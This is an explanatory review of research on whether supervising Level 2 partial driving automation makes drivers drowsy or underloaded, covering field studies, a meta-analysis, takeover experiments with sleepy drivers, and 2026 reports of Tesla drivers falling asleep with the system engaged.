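The drivers did become more relaxed in another way. The cars warned drivers when they detected too little pressure on the steering wheel or, in the Cadillac, eyes off the road. Among drivers who received any warnings, these became more frequent over the weeks, and some drivers treated them as a nuisance to silence with a touch of the wheel. In a survey reported in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), the same drivers said they had become increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander. Drivers' minds can wander without yawns or heavy eyelids, so Cooper's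 fatigue results can't rule this out.

### Why the two comparisons differ

The drivers tended to switch the automation on when the road was easy. Cooper and colleagues counted the difficulties present at any moment, such as slow traffic, bad weather or roadworks, and found that drivers used automation less as the number rose. In the survey, the drivers also said they were selective about when they used it. Their manual driving was therefore busier than average, and drivers are less likely to yawn in demanding conditions, whether or not the automation is on.

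A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a commute has 30 minutes of easy driving and 10 minutes of busy driving. With or without automation, the driver looks tired 4% of the time on easy stretches and 1% of the time on busy ones. On a day when she can choose when to use automation, she uses it for 28 of the easy minutes and two of the busy ones.

| | Easy minutes | Busy minutes | Share of time looking tired |
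|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 28 | 2 | 3.8% |
| Manual by choice | 2 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Manual by instruction | 30 | 10 | 3.25% |

Automation has no effect on the driver's fatigue, but it seems to more than double it when her automated driving is compared with the driving she chose to do by hand. The difference almost disappears when the comparison is with the day she had to drive by hand. A small gap remains because that day includes all the busy minutes, while the automated driving leaves most of them out.

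Cooper's averages fell in the same order. Fatigue was highest with automation, lowest when drivers chose to drive manually, and in between on days when they were told to. Drivers fidgeted most on the instructed days, far more than when they chose manual driving (p < .001), which also suggests that the two kinds of manual driving were different. People may fidget to fight boredom, and drivers who have to steer on an empty interstate may well get restless.

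The same reasoning can show whether choice of road explains the whole difference. If automation has no effect on fatigue, a free day as a whole should be as tiring as an instructed day as a whole. With *s* as the share of free-day driving under automation, this gives:

fatigue by instruction = *s* × fatigue with automation + (1 − *s*) × fatigue by choice

In the coded video, *s* was 124 ÷ 161, or 0.77, so the instructed days should have fallen 77% of the way from manual driving by choice to automation. They fell about halfway, roughly 1.4 standard errors from each. This is consistent with a small real effect of automation in addition to the effect of choosing easy roads.

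The data are too noisy to settle this. The two kinds of manual driving did not differ reliably in fatigue either (p = .368), so the direct evidence that drivers' choices changed their fatigue is weak. The evidence that they chose easier roads for automation is much stronger. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the extra fatigue may come more from when drivers use automation than from the automation itself, which is the most natural reading of the results. But the failure to find a reliable difference among 30 drivers (p = .353) does not rule one out.

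The commutes were also unlikely to make anyone very sleepy. The coded stretches averaged less than half an hour and were in daylight, when Ahlström's rested drivers also showed little effect. Drivers could also do things that the simulator researchers had forbidden. They listened to the radio more with automation on than in either kind of manual driving, perhaps partly to stay alert. They knew about the cameras, which may have made them more careful. Of the 30 drivers, 29 had cars that monitored pressure on the steering wheel, so the study provides almost no evidence about hands-free driving.

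### When there is no instructed day

Most studies of ordinary driving record people in their own cars and compare time with the system on to time with it off, without any days on which the researchers forbid automation. If Cooper's team had made only that comparison, for which it found p = .016, it could easily have concluded that automation makes drivers tired.

Researchers can reduce this bias by matching each automated stretch with a manual one in similar traffic, on a similar road and at the same hour. Matching helps only with conditions that the cameras and sensors record, and a driver's reasons for switching the system on are harder to observe. She may do it because she is bored or already sleepy. If she was already sleepy, the video will still show a drowsy driver with automation on, even though the drowsiness began first.

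The bias can also work in the opposite direction and make automation look harmless. A driver who feels herself getting drowsy may switch the system off and steer to wake herself up, so some of her sleepiest minutes would count as manual driving. Choosing one day a week at random avoids the bias in all these cases, because the driver can't arrange for her tired days to fall on the days with automation.

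Where researchers can't give such instructions, they could use the minutes just before each activation as a baseline. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier study of phone use that did this with the 30 seconds before drivers picked up the phone. With automation, such a baseline would show whether a driver's eyelids were already drooping when she turned the system on. It would show less about the effects of automation over a long drive, because she would have changed in other ways by then.

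### Do drivers switch it on because they are drowsy?

AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a much larger study, conducted with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, of more than 230 drivers of Level 2 cars, each recorded for up to 18 months. The researchers plan to measure how often drivers are drowsy or doing something else when the system is on, and when it is available but off. They also plan to examine how much these states contribute to crashes and near crashes, and whether drivers turn the system on when they are becoming drowsy or want to do something distracting. By July 2026, the foundation had published the project's aims and plan but no results.

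Cooper's results from the instructed days cast doubt on the project's main comparison, between the system on and the system available but off. If that comparison shows more drowsiness with the system on, the researchers will still have to rule out easy roads and tired drivers as the cause, so the question about activation is essential to understanding the rest. The project has more than seven times as many drivers as the Utah study, and its 18 months of ordinary driving should include the long trips and late nights that the Utah study's daylight commutes left out.

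The right remedy depends on whether supervising makes alert drivers sleepy or drivers switch the system on because they are already sleepy. If supervising causes the sleepiness, designers could give drivers more to do or limit how long they supervise without a break. If sleepy drivers are choosing to use the system, the car could check their eyes before the system turns on. That could backfire, though, because a drowsy driver who is refused might keep steering by hand.

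Automation could also make people more willing to drive tired, which is one of the concerns behind the AAA Foundation's project. Someone who would once have stayed the night with friends may set off at midnight because the car will do most of the driving. Neither Ahlström's experiment nor Cooper's could detect this, because Ahlström's group arranged the drives and Cooper's drivers had to get to work anyway. Even data from the instructed days would not reveal it, since they can show only how people drive once they are on the road.

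## Is supervising partial automation mental underload or extra work?

On average, supervising a Level 2 car takes about as much mental effort as driving it manually. This counts against the underload theory, which holds that a supervising driver has too little to do. But most of the evidence is averaged over whole drives, many of them short, and researchers disagree about how to interpret one of the main measures, the time a driver takes to press a button.

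### Seventy-one drivers on two interstates

In *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), 71 people aged 21 to 64 drove up to four Level 2 cars around Salt Lake City: a Cadillac CT6, a Nissan Rogue, a Tesla Model 3 and a Volvo XC90. They drove on two interstates, one fairly straight and busy, the other quieter and winding. On each, they drove out for about 20 minutes and then back, one way with the automation on and the other way by hand, in varying order. A researcher sat beside them, and they were not allowed to use a phone, play music or open a window.

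The drivers did a detection response task (DRT) on every drive, pressing a switch attached to one finger against the steering wheel whenever a small motor on the arm vibrated. Electrodes towards the back of the head recorded alpha waves, which weaken when people look at something attentively.

| Measure | Manual | Automation | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRT response time | 474 ms | 486 ms | Yes (p = .038) |
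| DRT signals answered | 96% | 95% | Yes (p < .001) |
| Alpha power | 2.35 | 2.24 | Barely (p = .049) |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 73.6 | 73.5 | No |
| Nervousness (1–5) | 1.68 | 1.86 | Yes (p < .001) |
| Excitement (1–5) | 2.55 | 2.69 | Yes (p < .001) |
| Inattention (1–5) | 2.17 | 2.13 | No |

Strayer and his co-authors concluded that drivers paid slightly more attention to the road when the automation was on. Their best argument is that turning on the automation had much the same effect as moving to a harder road. Like the automation, the more winding of the two interstates slowed responses (from 471 to 489 milliseconds) and weakened alpha waves.

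However, the differences are tiny, with automation explaining at most 2.7 percent of the variation in any measure and only about 0.1 percent for alpha. Amy McDonnell and colleagues, from the same laboratory, analysed the brain recordings separately in 2021 and found no difference in alpha between automated and manual driving.

The drivers were also mostly new to the technology, and the novelty alone may have kept them watching. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports in its summary of the study, which has the same title, that more than 80 percent of them would not feel comfortable using the automation without monitoring the car closely. They may feel differently after a month of use.

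### After six weeks of commuting

The Utah team tested the effect of practice on 30 new drivers, the commuters whose yawns Cooper's group counted. Strayer and colleagues (2023) gave them the DRT on the same two interstates before and after their six to eight weeks with a Level 2 car. Average response times, in milliseconds, were:

| Road | Session | Manual | Automation | Extra time with automation |
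|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Before practice | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| Straight | After practice | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| Winding | Before practice | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| Winding | After practice | 434 | 479 | 45 |

Automation slowed responses on both roads, by more than in the 2020 study. Practice removed over half of this slowing on the straight road but almost none of it on the winding one. Neither automation nor practice had a reliable effect on alpha waves or on the theta waves at the front of the head that usually grow stronger with mental effort.

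The researchers concluded from practised drivers' faster responses on the easy interstate that these drivers were paying less attention to the road. That follows only if slower presses are a sign of attention to the road. A sleep researcher might conclude from the same figures that practice had made the drivers more alert.

The difference between the roads is also less certain than it looks. The statistical analysis of roughly 56,000 button presses by 30 people allowed for some people being slower than others overall, but not for automation slowing some people more than others. This omission tends to make results look more significant than they are, yet the p-value for the finding that practice helped mainly on the straight road was still no lower than .02. Automation's overall effect on response times is more certain because it appeared on both roads and in both sessions.

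### The same drives in eight periods

Biondi and colleagues divided the drives into eight successive periods and found that responses slowed over time, more steeply with the automation on. They interpreted this as a vigilance decrement and argued that partial automation makes it worse.

Their data are almost certainly the same as those in the 2020 study. Both teams used the same four car models, and the Volvo had the slowest responses in both analyses. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) lists Biondi's sample as 25 women and 46 men, the same as in the 2020 study. Strayer and McDonnell also co-authored both studies. So the steeper slowing is probably a pattern in the same drives that averaging over each drive hid, rather than independent evidence against the 2020 conclusion.

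If the drives are the same, nobody supervised for much more than 20 minutes without a break, so the slowing developed about as early as the fall in hazard detection in Greenlee's simulator. Some of the slowing may come from boredom with answering a buzz on the arm every few seconds, which is a dull watching task, rather than from driving. But people did the same task when they drove by hand, so boredom with it alone doesn't explain why responses slowed more under automation.

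### Three readings of a slow button press

Researchers have explained slower DRT responses under automation in three ways. The usual explanation, built into the international standard for the test, is that supervising the car raises workload and leaves less mental capacity for responding to the test. Strayer's group offered a more favourable version of this explanation in 2020, suggesting that drivers were choosing to give more of their attention to the road. Biondi's group proposed instead that drivers were disengaging and would have been slow to respond to anything.

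The Utah laboratory's own interpretation has changed. In 2018 Biondi, Strayer and others found poorer detection under automation and took it as a sign of *lower* workload. Vasta and Biondi say that the slowing across the eight periods arguably indicates a growing workload, but elsewhere they cite the same experiment as evidence that poor DRT performance can result from a low workload.

The DRT alone can't settle this, as Strayer and colleagues acknowledged in 2020. They set out in advance what each measure should show if drivers were over-aroused or under-aroused, and only the DRT had the same prediction for both. The table below extends their scheme to the three explanations, and its last two rows are inferences.

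| Measure | Higher workload | More attention to the road | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRT responses | Slower | Slower | Slower |
| Alpha waves | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger |
| Heart rate | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Eyes | On whatever causes the work, perhaps the dashboard | On the road | Off the road or half closed |
| Response to a real hazard | No clear prediction | Faster | Slower |

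Alpha waves are therefore the most useful addition for detecting disengagement. Researchers would also need to track the driver's eyes or test her with hazards to distinguish a higher workload from greater attention to the road. A driver struggling to understand the car's display has a high workload, but that workload doesn't help her see a stopped lorry.

Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, examined how well the measures agreed in the same 71 drivers. With the automation on, drivers who responded more slowly had stronger alpha waves (r = .26), and individual drivers also tended to have stronger alpha waves on the occasions when they responded more slowly (r = .19). If slow responses came from close attention to the road, they should have been accompanied by weaker alpha waves.

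The correlation between people may only reflect age, since the older drivers had both slower responses and stronger alpha waves on average. Age can't explain the correlation within the same person. That correlation is evidence for disengagement and against extra attention to the road, but it is weak evidence, because a correlation of .19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation. It also reflects only differences between automated drives, so automation could still slow the average driver by giving her more to do, even if her mind wandered on her slowest drives.

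Lohani's group found that most of the measures were only weakly related and concluded that they capture different aspects of mental demand. That makes it risky to substitute one measure for another. The Utah team recorded both alpha waves and response times throughout the drives, so a more direct test would be to plot alpha waves across the same eight periods in which responses slowed. If alpha waves grew stronger as responses slowed, and did so more under automation, Biondi's explanation would be much more plausible.

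Hand position seems unlikely to explain the slower responses. Drivers had to press the switch against the steering wheel, which takes longer with a hand in the lap. If that had caused the slowing, it should have been greater in the Cadillac, which monitors the driver's eyes instead of checking for pressure on the wheel. But automation slowed responses by similar amounts in all four cars.

### Tesla owners and newcomers

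Another way to interpret DRT results is to compare them with how hard drivers think they are working. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, made this comparison using a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways. Eight of the 16 participants owned Teslas, and nearly all of these owners used the car's Autopilot system daily. The other eight had never used driving automation. Everyone drove with and without Autopilot on the busy Amsterdam ring road and on a straight, quiet motorway, where they mostly followed a lorry at about 85 km/h. In each condition, they responded to the DRT's tones for five minutes and then rated their workload.

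The owners said that driving with Autopilot was less work than driving by hand, while the newcomers said it was about the same. Yet drivers responded to the tones more slowly with Autopilot on, particularly in heavy traffic. Stapel and his co-authors concluded that drivers underestimate how demanding it is to monitor the car attentively.

Disengagement could also explain why owners find supervising easy and respond slowly, but extra work is more likely. Drivers supervised for only about ten minutes in each condition, which left little time for a vigilance decrement. Their responses also slowed most in heavy traffic, where a supervisor has more to watch and less reason to disengage.

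The experiment was small, however, with usable DRT results from only six of the owners. They came from a Tesla owners' forum, so they may have been keener on Autopilot than most drivers, and one was the safety instructor, who had already sat through eight other people's drives. The researchers also let drivers talk, which slowed responses by 240 milliseconds, five times the largest effect of automation in the Utah studies. Some of that delay may have come from speech making the tone harder to hear. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded responses made while drivers were speaking.

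If the owners were working harder than they felt they were, they might take on other tasks, thinking they had attention to spare. Vasta and Biondi describe two road studies, by Frederik Naujoks and colleagues and by Ignacio Solís-Marcos and colleagues, in which only drivers who already had experience with automation did more secondary tasks when it was on. Either overconfidence or boredom could explain this.

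### The average of 41 studies

Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies that compared Level 2 automation with manual driving, 19 on roads and 22 in simulators. They converted each result to a standardised mean change, which is the difference between the two conditions divided by the normal spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In the table, a negative figure means that the thing measured was greater under automation than in manual driving, and a positive figure means it was smaller.

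| Outcome | Standardised mean change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, all measures | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Workload from behavioural tests, mostly the DRT | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Workload from physiological measures | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Workload from drivers' own ratings | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | −0.51 | −0.73 to −0.29 |
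| Secondary tasks, all studies | −0.28 | −0.51 to −0.05 |
| Secondary tasks, simulators only | −0.76 | −1.03 to −0.48 |
| Secondary tasks, real roads only | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.07 |

The interval around the overall workload result excludes even a small average difference in either direction, which counts against the idea that supervising is much less demanding than driving. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that journals had favoured significant results, and argue that the missing studies would make a difference even less likely.

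But the average combines measures with opposing results. Workload appeared slightly higher under automation in behavioural tests, but drivers themselves tended to rate it lower, much as Stapel's Tesla owners did. They rated automation as clearly less work only in studies where they also had a secondary task in both conditions (0.58, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.85). Without one, their ratings hardly differed (0.06). Automation may therefore feel like less work mainly when drivers have another task to do.

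Some of the measures may not belong together. Vasta and Biondi count the yawns and drooping eyelids of Cooper's commuters as signs of workload, though an underloaded driver would yawn too. They also describe stronger alpha waves as a sign of higher workload, while the Utah team interprets them as a sign of lower workload. If Vasta and Biondi scored the brain recordings that way, the physiological average could be near zero because contradictory results cancelled out.

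The studies also overlap. The total of 1,482 participants includes the 30 commuters twice and, assuming Biondi's sample is the same one, the 71 Utah drivers three times, which leaves about 1,310 different people. The analysis treats these studies as independent, so the duplication probably makes the workload intervals too narrow, especially for the DRT.

The clearest result is that people looked away from the road more under automation, a medium-sized effect with no sign of publication bias. Some of those glances were part of supervising, since drivers have to check the dashboard to see what the system is doing. But glances to other places off the road also increased (−0.40). Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look around to bring their workload back up to a comfortable level. This fits the left-hand side of the inverted U, but people may also look away just because they can when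 the car steers itself.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that automation generally makes drivers attend more closely to the road. The Utah drivers may have been exceptions because they were new to the automation and had a researcher in the passenger seat. Supervision by researchers may also explain why secondary tasks increased so much in simulators but hardly at all on real roads, since in most of the road studies a researcher was monitoring the drivers or had restricted phone use. The simulator figure comes from only three samples, though, so it is a poor guide to how much secondary tasks would increase if nobody were watching.

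### How an average hides a decline

Nearly all the figures in the meta-analysis compare one average for a whole drive with another. Two drives can have the same average even if attention holds up in one and falls away in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's responses slow by 2 milliseconds per period when she steers and by 6 when she supervises, over eight periods:

| | Period 1 | Period 4 | Period 8 | Average of periods 1–4 | Average of all eight |
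|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 470 ms | 476 ms | 484 ms | 473 ms | 477 ms |
| Automation | 456 ms | 474 ms | 498 ms | 465 ms | 477 ms |

With automation, the driver responds 14 milliseconds faster at the start of the drive than without it and 14 milliseconds slower at the end, so automation seems to make no difference over the whole drive. If the researchers had stopped after the fourth period, they would have concluded that automation helped.

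Biondi's group found no overall difference between automated and manual driving, but responses slowed at different rates in the two conditions. Scanlon and colleagues found the same for responses to hazards in a simulator. Vasta and Biondi describe an hour-long experiment with 58 people in which supervisors responded faster than manual drivers for the first ten minutes, but not on average over the whole drive.

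Vasta and Biondi find the evidence on changes over time too mixed to support a firm conclusion. It is less mixed than they suggest, because they misreport one of their counterexamples. They cite the Utah practice study as showing that responses became faster later in an automated drive, but the faster responses came on a different drive six to eight weeks later.

In the most informative of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 48 people drive or supervise in a simulator for an hour. The two groups did not differ overall in DRT responses or alpha waves, but after 40 minutes the supervising drivers responded more slowly and had stronger alpha waves, the combination that points to disengagement. In a simulator study by Erika Miller and Linda Boyle (2019), drivers' glances away from the road grew longer towards the end of a 40-minute drive, but only under automation. Drives of 20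 minutes, like those in Utah, are too short to show either change.

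## What happens when the car errs and its supervisor is drowsy or asleep?

Drowsy drivers often get their hands on the wheel about as fast as alert drivers after a takeover alarm, though they may steer more roughly afterwards. Most of that evidence comes from Level 3 automation, where the car alerts the driver to take over. A Level 2 car can make a mistake without any alarm, leaving nothing to wake a driver whose eyes are closed. Police and news reports from 2026 show that some people fall asleep in moving Level 2 cars, but not how often this happens or whether the automation made them sleepy.

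### Extremely drowsy on the autobahn

In *Highly automated driving*, Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues used a right-hand-drive Audi to simulate a Level 3 car on Germany's A9 motorway. Each of the 31 participants, all Audi employees, sat on the left, where a German driver normally sits, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals. A researcher drove the car from the right-hand seat, behind a curtain. The participants knew this, but the team told them to relax as if the car were driving itself.

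Two more researchers in the back watched the participant's face on a screen and rated drowsiness from 1 to 6. At level 4 the eyes closed for one or two seconds at a time, and at level 6 for four seconds or more. When the participant reached a chosen level, a sound and a message signalled her to take over. Brake lights appeared on two of three small screens that represented the lanes ahead, and she had up to seven seconds to steer towards the third.

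Of the 30 people with usable ratings, 23 reached level 4, after half an hour on average, and 19 reached level 6, after 42 minutes on average. The experiment took place in the daytime and did not deprive anyone of sleep, but the researchers banned coffee and conversation and played relaxing music. The table gives average times for the few people who responded at all three levels.

| | Not drowsy (level 1) | Drowsy (level 4) | Extremely drowsy (level 6) |
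|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel (9 people) | 1.74 s | 1.49 s | 1.49 s |
| Wheel fully turned (8 people) | 2.09 s | 1.74 s | 1.72 s |

Drowsy people were slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = .368 and p = .107). Everyone responded to every request, so an alarm can evidently alert someone who is nodding off.

The experiment can't show that drowsiness is harmless, because eight or nine people are too few to rule out modestly slower responses. Practice may also have hidden some slowing, since these people received the requests in order of increasing drowsiness. To check for this, the researchers gave a second group its first request of the drive at drowsiness level 4, and it responded about as fast as the first group had at that level. But both groups had rehearsed before the drive, and every request on the motorway called for steering left, whereas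 in a real emergency the driver may have to work out what is wrong before acting.

### Where the studies disagree

*Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, the 2025 review of 29 experiments, covers Level 2 and above, though most of this research concerns Level 3. Each experiment measured both drowsiness and how well the driver took over. Twelve were new since an earlier review in 2022.

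Experiments conflict on whether drowsiness slows the driver's response. Weinbeer's group found no slowing, and neither did Goncalves and colleagues in their Munich simulator. Other researchers cite Vogelpohl's experiment as evidence that fatigue slows reactions. The teams defined drowsiness differently and gave drivers different emergencies, so both results could be right.

Age may also hide the effect of drowsiness on takeovers. Younger drivers become drowsy more easily, but the reviewers found that older drivers steered later and crashed more often after a takeover request. In a group of mixed ages, the drowsiest people may therefore be young drivers with quick reactions. A comparison of drowsy and alert people could then show no difference even if drowsiness slows everyone. Weinbeer's group avoided this problem by comparing each person with themselves.

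The reviewers name four gaps: few checks on real roads, too little variety in measures of drowsiness, reliance on a single kind of takeover, and no account of how drowsiness affects the response. The last gap matters most for Level 2. An alarm removes most of the danger if drowsiness mainly delays the moment a driver notices a problem, but it helps much less if drowsiness also impairs her judgement once she is awake.

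### Fast hands, rough steering

The driver's first hand movement is a poor guide to what the car does next. Researchers judge the quality of a takeover partly by how hard the driver brakes or swerves, and partly by how close she comes to a crash. They often measure that closeness by the lowest time to collision during the manoeuvre. Time to collision is the gap to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres from a stopped lorry and approaching at 15 metres a second has two seconds left.

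Swerving is riskier than a small difference in reaction time might suggest. If a driver moves smoothly sideways by a distance *d* in a time *T*, the peak sideways acceleration is roughly:

peak acceleration = 2π*d* ÷ *T*²

Moving 3.5 metres sideways to change lanes in four seconds produces a sideways acceleration of about 1.4 metres per second squared, which passengers barely notice. If a startled driver makes the same lane change in two seconds, the acceleration is four times as high, about 5.5 metres per second squared, and the car may skid on a wet road.

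Drowsy drivers show signs of responding in this way. In Goncalves's experiment, they swerved harder but were no slower to respond. Some of Weinbeer's participants made a startled sound at the request, but only at higher levels of drowsiness. Weinbeer and colleagues suspect that the slightly faster responses in their study were startled ones, and warn that a loud alarm might produce more of them. They could not test this because the participants had a dummy wheel that did not steer the car.

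In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied people who had been asleep. Their simulated car allowed the driver to sleep, which even Level 3 does not, so the results can only suggest what might happen at Level 2. Twenty-four people who had slept about four hours the night before reclined in their seats for up to an hour. When an alarm sounded, they had to take over within 30 seconds and drive into a town.

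Drivers made more driving errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep, but their delay in taking over was not statistically significant. The delay was clearest after the lightest stage. Measuring only takeover time would therefore have missed the drivers who made the most errors.

After waking from deeper sleep, the drivers still showed the slow brain waves typical of sleep, but their hearts beat faster. Tomzig's group attributes this combination to the stress of having to act at once. Because of this grogginess, known as sleep inertia, aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking. Seven passengers were hurt in the events that followed, which the incident report attributed to sleep inertia.

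### When no alarm sounds

A takeover request alerts a drowsy driver that something is wrong, and its noise may also wake her, but a silent failure comes with no alert or noise. Mole and colleagues grade silent failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. For example, if the car is 90 centimetres from the edge of the road and drifts towards it at 30 centimetres a second, she has three seconds to notice and correct the drift.

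An example with invented numbers shows how closed eyes can delay a driver's correction. Suppose that an alert driver corrects a drift two seconds after it begins, and that the car would leave its lane after three and a half seconds. A very drowsy driver is just as quick when her eyes are open, but she closes them for four seconds once a minute. If the drift begins at a random moment, there is a one in 15 chance that her eyes are closed, in which case her correction is delayed by two seconds on average. Her overall average response is therefore only 0.13 seconds slower than the alert driver's.

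If the car starts to drift in the first two and a half seconds of an eye closure, it leaves its lane before the drowsy driver can correct it. This happens in about one in 24 drifts, while the alert driver corrects every one. An alarm that opened the drowsy driver's eyes at once would prevent nearly all of these lane departures. Experiments that use an alarm and report average reaction times could therefore find almost no effect of drowsiness, even if drowsy drivers sometimes missed failures that came without an alarm.

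The Level 3 results do apply to failures that a Level 2 system detects and announces. The reviewers' findings suggest that Level 2 drivers might even do better than Level 3 drivers, since people who had to monitor the road braked sooner, steered less abruptly and kept a longer time to collision. But a driver gets this benefit only while she is watching the road, and drowsiness interrupts that. Saxby's students, who braked later for an unannounced van after supervising, are closer to the Level 2 case, but they had already resumed driving when the van appeared.

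### A patrol car in a closed lane

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla passed flares and cones on Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, entered four closed lanes at motorway speed and hit a parked patrol car from behind. The crash seriously injured two officers inside, and two others ran out of the way. The driver, a 22-year-old man, told the California Highway Patrol that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. Investigators said he was not drunk. FSD is a Level 2 system that can obey traffic signals and change lanes, but Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive.

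News outlets disagreed about whether the system was on. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* notes that CBS Sacramento reported on 16 October that investigators described the car as operating in FSD mode, while NBC Bay Area reported that its status was unknown. The driver's statement can't settle this, since he may have been asleep at the time and had a reason to shift some of the blame to the car.

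A Highway Patrol spokesman told SFGATE that the brakes seemed to have come on one or two seconds before the impact. Either the driver woke or the car braked by itself. A car going 65 miles an hour needs about four seconds of hard braking to stop, so two seconds would only have halved its speed. An awake driver could have started braking at the flares and cones.

### Forty-three videos and a letter

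A month earlier, on 9 September, the Illinois congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi had written to the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, about sleeping Tesla drivers. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026) summarises the letter, which cites an NBC News investigation. NBC found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026.

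Krishnamoorthi asked whether the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, had assessed how well Tesla monitors its drivers. He also asked how many crashes involving drowsy or inattentive drivers the agency had identified since January 2024, and what findings would lead it to demand a recall. He wanted answers by 30 September.

Tesla, NHTSA and the transportation department did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). In late November, SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (2026) described the letter but mentioned no reply. NHTSA already had two large open investigations of FSD, but one concerns poor visibility and the other traffic violations.

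NHTSA had objected to part of Tesla's approach before Krishnamoorthi did. According to WIRED, whose report he cites, Tesla began showing some drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla about the idea, citing company statements from August 2025. She argued that promoting the system to drowsy drivers contradicts Tesla's manuals, which require an attentive driver, and implies that the car does not need constant monitoring.

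A drowsy driver who refuses to stop may be safer in a car that keeps its lane, so the message may make the journey safer for someone who would otherwise have carried on driving by hand. But it makes the journey more dangerous for a driver who would otherwise have pulled over for a nap.

### Why sleeping drivers end up on video

Videos and police reports show that people fall asleep in these cars and that the cars can keep driving. In 2018 a Tesla travelled along a California highway at 70 miles an hour with its driver apparently asleep, until police stopped it by pulling in front and slowing down (Kelleher, 2018, in Fortune). OECD's *Intoxicated Driver Relies on Tesla Autopilot, Car Stops on Florida Highway* (2026) describes a car that eventually stopped by itself on the highway after detecting that the woman driving it was unresponsive.

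It is often unclear whether a particular driver was asleep. In August 2026 an officer in British Columbia pulled over a Tesla in rush-hour traffic because the driver's eyes were closed and his hands were off the wheel. The driver denied having been asleep, according to B.C. RCMP's *Video shows police diverting from another call* (2026). A video may show even less. Fox 7 Austin's *Is this Cybertruck driver asleep at the wheel* concerns a 27-second clip of a man with his head tilted back, who could have been asleep, ill or joking.

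The 43 videos also don't show how common sleeping is. Someone who falls asleep while steering will usually leave the lane within seconds, and the result is a crash report. With automation on, the car may continue for miles, long enough for a passenger in the next lane to take out a phone, as one did in another case that month, described in B.C. RCMP's *Two witnesses help police ticket sleeping Tesla driver on Highway #1* (2026). Even if drivers slept equally often with and without automation, nearly all the videos would show automated cars. The videos also don't show how many crashes were avoided because the car held its lane.

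The cases can't show why the drivers fell asleep either. The Florida woman was heavily intoxicated when she switched on Autopilot to get home, and police suspected that the 2018 driver was drunk. Alcohol can make people fall asleep in ordinary cars too. A driver may also have been short of sleep before setting off, and supervising the car may only have revealed that sleepiness, as Flynn-Evans and colleagues argue.

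Some drivers sleep on purpose. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that one owner told NBC he sleeps while FSD is running and that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved. More rest or a more engaging task might help a driver who tries to supervise and fails, but would do little to change the mind of one who has decided not to.

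### Counting the crashes on both sides

To learn whether automation makes sleepy driving more or less dangerous overall, researchers would have to compare all the drowsy miles people drive with automation and without it, including those that end safely. The number of crashes depends on two things:

crashes = drowsy miles × crashes per drowsy mile

Automation may increase the first and reduce the second. The table uses invented figures for a group of drivers who cover 100 million miles by hand, then make the same journeys with automation, and then add some late-night journeys they would not have risked before.

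| | Drowsy miles (millions) | Crashes per million drowsy miles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Automation, same journeys | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Automation, with extra late-night journeys | 5.5 | 4 | 22 |

In the second row, automation doubles the drowsiness but still prevents four crashes. In the third, each drowsy mile is as safe as before, but the extra journeys more than cancel that benefit. Automation would look harmful in both rows if researchers counted only sleeping drivers, and they would miss the harm in the third if they looked only at crashes per mile.

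Real figures would have to compare driving with and without automation on similar roads at similar hours, since a quiet motorway is safer than a city street either way. They would also need video of drivers in both conditions, a record of whether the system was on, and a way to account for drivers who switch it on because they are already tired. Leaving automation off on randomly chosen days, as in Cooper's Utah study, would deal with the last problem.

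Public crash data don't show what happens when the car errs and its supervisor is drowsy or asleep. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter accusing Tesla of using misleading statistics to promote FSD and criticising gaps in the data NHTSA collects. Tesla's leaders have said FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers, a figure researchers dispute, according to the Miami Herald. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not comment.

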